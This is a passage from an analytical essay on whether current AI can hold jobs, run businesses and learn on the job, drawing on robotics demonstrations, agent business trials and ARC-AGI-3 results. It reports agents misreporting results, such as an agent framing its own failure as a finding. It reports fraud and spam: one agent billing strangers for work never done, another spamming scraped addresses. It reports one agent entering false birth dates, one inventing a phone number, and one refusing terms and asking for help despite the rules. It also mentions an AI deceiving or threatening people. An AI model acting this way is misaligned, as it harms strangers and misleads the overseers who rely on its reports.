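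In 2013, a team of robots at MIT called IkeaBot assembled a small Ikea table in ten minutes without human help. The robots inferred the order of assembly from the shapes of the parts, so they didn't have to read the instructions. A simple table also leaves few ways to go wrong. Nobody seems to have published a demonstration of a robot unpacking an unfamiliar item and building it from the printed instructions.

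### What share of jobs?

Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed the employment test in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. It would measure progress by the fraction of jobs "that can be acceptably performed by machines". To colleagues who might call this too difficult, he replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes him at length.

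He was interested in breadth, and in machines that people could teach new jobs, as they would teach a new employee. But on his measure, a thousand specialised machines that each did one job would score as well as one machine that had learned a thousand jobs. Adams and colleagues worried about the same weakness in any long list of tasks, since a developer could combine narrow programs and switch between them.

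Nilsson illustrated the test with 22 jobs from an American job listing. About eight are mainly desk or conversation work, including programmer, paralegal, proofreader and marriage counselor. Another eight or so are manual, including dishwasher, roofer's helper and farm worker. The rest, such as security guard and hotel manager, mix the two. An AI that did all the desk jobs perfectly but had no body would score about 36% ($8/22$). Nilsson didn't say whether to count every job equally or weight each by the number of people who do it. Weighting would change the score, because there are far more dishwashers than geographers.

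He said that a machine need only be able to do a job, whether or not anyone had hired it, partly because he expected many of today's jobs to disappear. The test therefore measures capability and is separate from the claim about slow deployment.

MIRI suggested turning the idea into a fixed list of jobs with a vocational exam for each, and admitted that probably no single human could pass them all. Nobody seems to have run such a test. The nearest substitutes measure individual tasks, not whole jobs. MIT researchers Matthias Mertens and Neil Thompson, with colleagues, estimate that AI's success rate on text-related tasks that take people three to four hours rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to 65% in late 2025, at a minimally sufficient standard of quality. Holding a job takes more than completing such tasks, and The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* attributes the difference to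 "messiness", such as ambiguous instructions and situations where the outcome matters more than the steps.

Companies are also trying robots in some of the manual jobs on Nilsson's list. One is housekeeping, which involves most of the same difficulties as the coffee test. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids to clean cluttered homes.

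### Does a clumsy robot mean a harmless AI?

An AI that can't make coffee could still have the abilities that the Singapore Consensus lists as threats to human control, such as hacking, persuasion and acquiring money. Many people who define AGI exclude physical tasks for similar reasons, and on this view a robot's failure to make coffee is evidence only of limits in robotics. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, ranks AI by how it compares with skilled adults at non-physical tasks. Marcus included competent cooking in the bet he offered Musk in 2022, but left physical tasks out of his later bet with Brundage.

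That is right if the robot fails because of its hands, but it may fail for other reasons. A robot that looks for the coffee in the bathroom, or pours before it has found a cup, has failed at common sense or planning. Skeptics such as LeCun would expect such failures from a system without a good model of the physical world, and the same weakness might hurt an agent in tasks that don't involve a robot.

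A person could operate the same robot by remote control to test whether its hardware is the obstacle. If the person makes the coffee and the AI doesn't, the problem is in the software. One operator pours coffee this way all day, which suggests that current hardware can handle at least that step. Figure's comparison supports the same conclusion, since better training raised the success rate sixfold without any change to the robot.

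Even then, the software at fault may not be a language model. Helix 2.5 started from random settings and did its initial training only on recorded human behaviour, unlike Figure's previous system, which was built on an existing vision-language model. Its successes and failures are therefore poor evidence about the current paradigm. Systems like HomeBody are more informative because a language model makes the decisions and separate controllers move the limbs. Researchers could count bad decisions separately from dropped objects over a few hundred attempts in unfamiliar kitchens. Frequent bad decisions would support the claim that new ideas are needed, but dropped objects would be almost no evidence for or against it.

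Robotics also affects how dangerous AI could be. An AI could do without people only if machines could run power stations, repair data centers and manufacture chips. Until robots can do that work, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity. This is an obstacle to the most extreme outcomes, but a weak defence against loss of control, because an AI could get people to do the physical work by paying, deceiving or threatening them.

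## Earning money and doing remote work

Much paid work needs only a computer, so an AI can attempt it without being held back by the limits of robotics. Such work also matters more for safety than making coffee does, because an agent with its own income could rent computing power and hire people to do what it couldn't.

### From $100,000 to $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed in 2023 replacing the Turing test with a business test. He said the Turing test doesn't show whether a system understands anything or can plan over long periods (Fortune, 2023). In his test, an AI gets $100,000 and has a few months to make $1 million on a retail website.

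Manifold Markets' *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* quotes his article setting out the details. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People may approve various points, open a bank account and sign documents, but the AI has to do all the work. Letting people approve things leaves a loophole, since a person who rejects nine bad products and approves the tenth has supplied much of the judgment. The Manifold question closes this loophole by requiring the AI to make the final decisions.

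The target is severe. To multiply its money by ten in $n$ months, a business has to grow each month by

$$g = 10^{1/n} - 1,$$

which is 47% for six months and 21% for a year. Most competent shopkeepers would fail, so an AI's failure is weak evidence that it can't run a business. A success would mean more, unless thousands of other agents had tried and failed. Profit also depends on the competition. If thousands of sellers used the same agent, they would bid up the price of advertising and undercut one another, so a very capable agent might pass only while few people had it.

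The Metaculus question *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) uses Suleyman's wording and a deadline of 1 January 2030. Its 57 forecasters at one point gave a 16.3% chance. The latest available figure is 12%, which appeared in the list of related questions on the page for Barnett's Turing test question in the fall of 2025, before any of the 2026 models came out.

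The Metatrends newsletter *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* says that AI is already passing the test, but no published trial has come close. Suleyman also predicted in 2023 that AI would create and sell products by itself within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*. Agents can now do this, though the best-documented attempts have lost money.

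### Simulated profits and real losses

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, built *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard with about $15,500, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,200, and GPT-5.6 Sol is fourth with $9,600. These scores are good evidence that models can pursue one goal through a very long series of small decisions.

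GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse with a real business. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, it had 24 hours, $350 and a working iPhone app with 61 users. It improved the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It ended with 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs reports a loss of $447. The agent's cash fell by only $99.50, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

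The contrast makes sense if the hard part is finding customers. A simulated vending machine comes with people who walk past it, whereas hardly anyone knows a new app exists.

In December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the closest thing yet to Suleyman's test. Three models each invented and launched five businesses, with $1,000 for each. Faisal (2026) describes the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. The agents had bank accounts, payment processing, a browser and email, but they couldn't send unsolicited messages. They had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

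| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first of the three models by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service and asked for human help 21 times, although the trial was meant to run without it. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is a poor measure of business skill.

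Fable 5.2 sold energy-code reports to builders and same-day funeral programmes to families, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something. Faisal gives about 4% as typical for human-run businesses. At that rate, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640 and cut the combined loss of its five businesses from $1,013 to roughly $70, ignoring the cost of filling the extra orders. That fits Andon Labs' conclusion that models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. However, these losses exclude computing costs, which caused GPT-5.6 Sol to fail.

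The trial also had no human competitors. The businesses opened on a Monday and their results were counted only through Thursday. Few new companies run by people would have made a profit by then either.

In January 2026, Suleyman added the condition that the agent must make the money legally, according to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026). *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) shows why this condition matters. Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a web forum and sent them spam. The seven agents earned nothing and cost almost $3,200, including about $2,800 to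 run the models. If a few of the strangers had paid, an evaluator who looked only at the bank balance would have ranked Qwen 3.8 first.

### Shops with an AI manager

Longer trials began in June 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small automated shop in Anthropic's office. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, summarises this experiment, Project Vend, and its later phases. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. In the second phase, with newer models and more locations, Anthropic reported that the business made a profit every week. But *Wall Street Journal* journalists manipulated the agent into giving everything away.

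For the third phase, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, the same sum as in Suleyman's test. Luna designed the brand, chose the products and hired staff. Five months later it had $60,000 left, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Sales were far below the cost of running the model. The reporter found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and had trouble buying a soda because Luna mistook the request for a lollipop order.

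A clerk at the store told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if the clerk ran the store and Luna, the AI, had a checklist. Luna tracked deliveries and dealt with suppliers, but it repeatedly asked staff to remove an electrical cover that it had mistaken for a coaster. The clerk still called it a "decent manager" that was flexible about time off.

In August, Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco store, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy on lateness, then forgotten it until someone reminded it. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. It also notes that such agents struggle to act without a prompt.

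Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had a better start. Andon Labs gave another agent, Mona, a lease, a budget and full authority over the business. In May, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the café's first two weeks. Curiosity about the AI may explain some of the early trade.

The AI Village, which AI Digest has run since April 2025, tests agents on a wider range of goals. Each agent has its own computer, and they share a group chat. The agents have tried to raise money for charity, organise a real event and attract newsletter subscribers. Kapoor and colleagues note that agents in 2025 often made things up, misjudged their own progress and got stuck in loops, but that models from late 2025 were notably better on all three counts.

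The models, tasks and amount of human help varied so much between these trials that comparisons are rough. Newer models seem better at staying on task and less prone to ruinous pricing. They remain bad at finding customers, and changing models in Project Vend didn't protect the agent from a determined manipulator. Honesty now varies by model. On sign-up forms in the December trial, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates, while Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one. Passivity has become a more obvious problem. Almost every agent in the seven-model trial chose to sleep for most of its 72 hours, and one slept for over 40 hours without a break.

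I think the forgotten policy and the sleeping support the skeptics more than the losses do. Many capable people fail to find customers, but a human manager who has written a rule about lateness can usually remember it without help. The claim that AI needs new ideas would lead us to expect this kind of forgetting from a system that doesn't retain what it learns.

### A colleague who needs no special treatment

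*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, popularized the idea of a *drop-in remote worker*, an AI that could take over a computer-based job without anyone redesigning the job. Aschenbrenner imagined an agent that joins a company like a new employee, reads its documents and messages, and works on projects for weeks. He thought companies would adopt such an agent more easily than a chatbot because they wouldn't have to rearrange their work around it. If he is right, the economic effects could arrive quite suddenly, which would count against the claim that deployment will be slow.

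Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, proposed a similar test, which he calls the Turing-AGI test. A judge designs several days of work for someone with a computer, a browser and video-call software. For example, the work might be to train as a call-center operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person. Unlike Nilsson's employment test, this one covers only remote work, but it includes learning the job. Because the judge chooses the work, developers can't know what to prepare for, and two AI systems might face tasks of very different difficulty. Nobody seems to have published a full trial.

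The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains 240 projects that clients paid freelancers to complete through the website Upwork, including 3D models, animations, architectural plans, music and web applications. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. People compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

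When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest scores, from July 2026, as 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains. The later score of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of all 240 projects.

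Part of the increase may come from changes to the test setup rather than from better models. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the right software. By July they had 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it met that agent's standards. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the evaluators had extended the time limit and added software, so those changes alone can't explain the jump.

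The agents aren't clearly cheaper than freelancers yet. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had used the full amount each time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, while clients paid freelancers an average of $600. A person would also have to pick out the good results, because an AI can't yet do this reliably. An AI judge tested by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge would have had to open the 3D model to see that it was malformed.

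### Why one test gives 4% and another 74%

OpenAI's GDPval also compares AI with professionals, but models do far better on it. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) compares the two tests.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 1,320, from 44 occupations |
| Source | Real freelance projects | Experts wrote them for the test |
| Typical result | Images, video, audio, 3D models | Text and office documents |
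| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

In both tests, human experts judge the results, and a tie counts as a success for the AI. Differences between the models don't explain the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the Remote Labor Index, and Brand and Burnham suspected that it would have scored above 74% on GDPval.

They attribute the gap to the longer tasks and to models' general weakness with images, sound and video. Later evidence favors the second explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on its index don't fall as projects take humans longer, and may rise slightly. A professional can transcribe music quickly where a model fails, while a model can finish some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours. So the gap probably has little to do with length and a lot to do with what the client wants. This is also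 a reason not to apply METR's time horizons to remote work in general, since they are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder.

The choice of software also widened the gap in scores. The agents worked in Linux, which doesn't run Photoshop, so they had to use less capable software than freelancers had often used for the same projects. The 4% therefore partly reflects the test setup.

Neither number measures the share of remote work that AI can do. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results people can judge by looking or listening, which overrepresents the work models are bad at. GDPval's tasks come with everything the worker needs, and their requirements don't change partway through. Brand and Burnham expect that even if models reached near-perfect scores, workers would still be needed but would shift to delegating and checking, as has happened in programming.

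Epoch AI's trial on its own work supports their caution. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its own staff. The 11 tasks included designing charts, drafting short articles and planning research. Most of this was the kind of office work on which models score well in GDPval, yet a manager would have rejected or revised every result. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs couldn't return an answer, then presented this as a discovery about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including newer ones, met the staff standard.

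Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so researchers at Epoch dropped that task from the trial and now partly automate it in their daily work. A job might disappear this way, one task at a time, without any AI ever being a drop-in replacement for the whole worker.

### One long task, closely watched

Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and 15 colleagues argue that benchmarks are becoming less useful for such questions. Developers can train models on any task that a computer can score, so benchmarks can overstate how well models perform elsewhere. They can also understate it, for example when an agent fails only because of a CAPTCHA.

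Kapoor and colleagues propose *open-world evaluations*, in which an agent attempts one long, messy task in the real world and researchers study its records closely. People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, as long as they report it. The aim is to find out early what agents can do under good conditions. Kapoor and colleagues admit that the method can't rank models, because results may vary more between runs of the same model than between models. It can also be hard to tell how much the human helpers contributed to a success.

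In the first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a widely available scaffold. The coding was deliberately easy, but the agent also had to write and host a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through a review it didn't control. It built and submitted a breathing exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved the app ten days later.

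The researchers counted two errors by the agent. It couldn't find the login details they had given it, so a person had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, though the app still passed review. The finished app has a sound switch that doesn't work. The invented number worries me more than the missing login details because nobody would have noticed it without reading the records.

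Quoted costs for this trial vary widely because they cover different things. Building and submitting the app cost about $25. The whole run cost about $1,000 because the agent kept checking whether Apple had replied. Checking every five minutes for ten days would make 2,880 checks, at about 34 cents each. Setting up the agent beforehand took another $50 and eight hours of human work. The $25 figure matters most for a spammer, who could set up the agent once, check for replies once a day and submit thousands of apps. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published.

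This result was stronger than those from any of the shops, and the difference fits the rest of the evidence. Apple's process is long and fussy, but it has written requirements and a clear endpoint, and the agent didn't have to persuade anyone to download the app. The task in the group's second trial, on AI research, was much more open-ended.

### Agents with millions of users

Personal agents are now available to the public. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (December 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects, sometimes without being asked. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) reports that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in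 the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

So millions of people are at least willing to try an agent that can act for them, and it didn't take decades for that to happen. This is weak evidence against the slow-deployment claim, because Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with how long organisations take to change, and a consumer can sign up in minutes.

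The number of agent accounts is very poor evidence of autonomy. Someone may set up an agent and never use it again, or approve every email before the agent sends it. Even a busy agent may do nothing harder than reorder groceries, a task in which the user chooses the goal and soon notices a mistake. Companies could publish much better evidence, such as how many tasks their agents finish without the user stepping in, how long those tasks take, and how often users cancel or reverse what the agent did. An agent that handled a family's insurance claim over three months, including the phone calls and the appeal, would be better evidence of a drop-in worker than ten million more accounts.

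## Learning on the job and in unfamiliar settings

A new employee may be slow in the first month but hard to replace by the sixth, because they have learned which customers complain and which spreadsheet is wrong. A deployed language model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training, usually stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. An agent can therefore start a job knowing more than any human recruit and still make the same mistake in its hundredth session as in its first. Many skeptics think the ability to learn on the job is the main thing missing from the current paradigm. Developers can't easily teach a model the knowledge a particular job requires beforehand, because much of it exists only inside one company and some of it doesn't exist until the work begins.

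### Context, notes and weights

People use the word "learning" for three processes, and a system can be good at one and bad at another.

A model learns *in context* when it uses something it read or did earlier in the same session. For example, an agent can apply a filing system that a user explained an hour earlier. This kind of learning is quick, but it is lost when the session ends, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Scaffolds work around that limit by *compaction*, which replaces a long history with a summary.

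An agent can retain what it learns for months by writing notes, which the scaffold shows it in later sessions. This works well for facts, provided the agent records what will matter later and looks it up at the right moment. But the AI shop manager Luna forgot its own policy on lateness. Some skills are also hard to write down. A mechanic who can hear that a pump is about to fail may not be able to explain how they can tell.

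Updating a deployed model's weights might let it learn skills on the job, since this is how it acquired its skills in training. But new training can damage old abilities, and a company would have to keep one customer's secrets out of another customer's answers. Safety tests done before release would also have been run on an earlier version of the model. A developer might leave the weights fixed for these reasons even if it knew how to update them well, so the fixed weights in today's products are weaker evidence for skepticism than they seem.

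### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released a test of learning in unfamiliar settings in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the test's 135 small games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts. The first level is easy, and later levels combine its rules with new ones.

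The score depends on how many actions the agent needs, which penalises blind guessing. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. One that takes five times as many actions scores 4%, and the evaluators stop it at that point. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last is worth five times as much as the first.

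The human standard is higher than it sounds. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve every game means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The baseline is roughly the median among those who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

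Leading models scored very poorly at launch, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4%, GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and Grok 4.20 at 0.1%. An agent could reach 0.5% by completing the first level as efficiently as a person in about one game out of 13, and completing no other levels.

The two earlier tests in the series, which use static puzzles, no longer separate the leading models from people. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) stayed hard for AI models until reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) stayed hard for little more than a year. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second.

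### Winning a level without learning the game

Two models released soon after the launch, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays to find out why. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a correct strategy, and people then checked the findings.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth step that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint. It never inferred that it should rotate the container and then dip it to copy the target pattern. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted its moves as a result.

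The third kind of failure matters most for learning on the job. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake, so someone who had watched only that level would have concluded that the model had learned the game. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and the model kept a version of its mistaken theory and never recovered.

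The new-ideas claim would lead us to expect these failures, but the scaffold caused some of them. OpenAI examined the attempts of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn from a list of moves and some brief comments. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much. Even with these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester.

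### From half a percent to 100

ARC Prize has since reported scores from two setups. Its standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's reasoning between moves. The table combines ARC Prize's published scores on private games, including those in its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), with standard scores from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

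| Model | Date (2026) | Own notes only | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the test's designers had expected that an AI that solved a game might still need far more exploration than a person. Instead, GPT-6 Astra used an average of 52% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. This is strong evidence that the current paradigm can produce quick learning in context, at least where the rules are fixed and the goal is definite.

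The measure counts only actions, not how long a model thinks between them. GPT-6 Astra's best run was also expensive, at about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers around $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed.

The lower column of scores, where the model has only its own notes, may be more useful for judging whether models can learn on the job. A model with fixed weights can't hold ten weeks of work in its context, so it has to decide what to write down. GPT-6 Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had only its own notes. Fable 5.2 lost much less, which suggests that models are getting better at taking notes, although a game that takes a person 20 minutes is much shorter than ten weeks of work.

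ARC Prize has described carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning, and the leading models can now learn continually in that sense. But the test doesn't require a model to remember a game the following week, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of whether it would improve over months.

### The scaffold's share of the credit

Some scaffolds supply much more than memory. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds for three public games, then tested them on other games. One scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes much of the skill to the people who wrote the scaffold.

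By July a more general design had done much better. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. They reached 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, without changing either model's weights. However, they reran low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result, and the public games are easier than the private ones. Still, the method worked across 25 different games, which makes it hard to dismiss as a set of hints for a few of them.

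According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3, and the evaluators report the settings and the cost. This standard seems right for judging the current paradigm, which includes the scaffold, and people taking the test also keep their train of thought between moves.

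It is harder to check what a model was trained on. ARC Prize suspects that developers trained earlier models on many puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1 and 2, deliberately or not. Gemini 3, for example, used the puzzles' standard color code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. ARC-AGI-3's private games are deliberately different from its public ones, which makes this shortcut harder. But a developer could still train on thousands of similar invented games, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won a separate competition on private ARC-AGI-3 games with 72.56%. Entrants can build a system specifically for these games, so a high score alone doesn't show that the system could learn other kinds of tasks.

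### Pokémon, Slay the Spire and Baba

Commercial video games take much longer. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months, according to Planned Obsolescence. In June, Claude Fable 5 finished *FireRed*, a remake of the same game, in about 50 hours. Even at 100 tokens per step, the May run would total about 11 million tokens, far too many to fit in the model's context window. The agent must have relied on summaries or notes that were good enough for it to keep making progress for months.

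Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast that AI would manage this, argues that the fair comparison with a child is the computing each needs to learn the game. She puts a ten-year-old's brain at roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second and a leading model at $4 \times 10^{11}$ per token. In 50 hours the child would use

$$50 \times 3600 \times 10^{15} = 1.8 \times 10^{20}$$

operations, enough for the model to process 450 million tokens. She concludes that Claude learned the game more efficiently. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough, however, and fans have been publishing walkthroughs of *Pokémon Red* since the 1990s. The child has to discover where to go, while the model may partly remember. Finishing the game is better evidence of persistence than of learning.

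Cotra chose *Slay the Spire 2* for her harder forecast partly because models would have less to memorise about a new game. Players build a deck of cards as they climb a tower, and they face different cards and enemies on each attempt. With a scaffold built for the series, agents won 6 of 10 attempts at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. A top player with 50 hours of practice would do far better. In a more encouraging case cited by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol beat one of the sequel's randomized daily challenges, although the game came out after the model's training data ended. One win doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that the model didn't need a memorised guide.

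None of these totals shows whether the agents played better in their last attempts than in their first. An ideal test would compare an agent's first ten attempts at a game with its last ten at the same game.

The best check for memorised solutions comes from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. In *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Migdał and Grabowski searched all 522 winning runs for recalled solutions. Models recognised the game from the board, but a model retrieved a walkthrough in only one winning run, and it was for the wrong level. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 13 of the 14 levels in the game's second stage. A man playing the game for the first time, live on its release day, solved the level that neither model could. He was four times as fast as Fable 5 and 13 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol.

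Migdał and Grabowski acknowledge that the human player had an advantage, because he played the levels in order and could use what he learned from each one, while the models started every level from scratch. So the comparison can't show how much of his lead came from learning along the way.

### Systems that keep learning

Some systems already update their weights while in use. In *test-time training*, a system trains on the examples in a puzzle before answering it, then usually resets its weights before the next one. The technique raised the best score on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles to 53.5% in the 2024 competition. This shows that a model can learn from very little data, but not that it can build on what it learns for months without losing older skills.

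Agents can also store skill as software. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, it wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, added others for combat and predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what it saw. An agent that kept such tools could become better at its job without any change to its weights. Such tools would help less with skills that nobody knows how to program, such as calming an angry customer.

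No published trial seems to show a deployed agent getting steadily better at one job over several months. Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Given this lack of evidence, his prediction looks likely to fail, unless longer contexts and better notes count as a satisfying solution.

### Week one and week ten

A clean test would give an agent an unfamiliar job and compare its work in week one and week ten. The job might be customer support for a machine that isn't yet on sale, so that no manual or forum post could be in the training data. The developer would have to keep the same model throughout, since an upgrade could explain any improvement. If the system updates its own weights, the updates should come only from its work on the job.

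The evaluators would also need a second copy of the agent whose memory they erased every week. Suppose the copy with its memory intact goes from handling 60% to 75% of cases acceptably, while the erased copy goes from 60% to 65% because the later cases were easier. Only 10 of the 15 percentage points would come from learning. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably takes about 325 cases per copy in the final week, which is feasible for a support desk but not for a shop that makes three important decisions a month.

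Several new human employees should do the same job as the agent, because people don't always improve much either. In week ten, everyone should also get some problems that don't closely resemble any earlier case. An agent that has only collected answers would do well on repeated questions and badly on these. If the agent being tested kept pace with the new employees on both, with its weights unchanged, skeptics could no longer argue that a worker needs weights that learn. If it stayed at its week-one level despite good notes and plenty of computing power, that would be much better evidence that new ideas are needed than a low score on any game.

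## Discovering new mathematics and science, and doing AI research

Many skeptics expected language models to fail at discovery, which, unlike most learning on the job, requires finding something nobody knows yet. They argue that a system trained to predict human writing can rearrange what people have written but can't add to it. Thane Ruthenis's theory that models succeed only on problems close to ones already solved is a version of this argument. It implies that a model could pass every exam in a subject without advancing the subject.

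The argument depends largely on what "rearrange" means. Einstein's general theory of relativity uses geometry that mathematicians had developed decades earlier, so human discoveries are partly rearrangement too. The argument gives reason to expect failure only if models can't combine old ideas in ways very different from any example they have seen, or can't invent a new idea when the old ones aren't enough.

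### Fish oil, relativity and a bet

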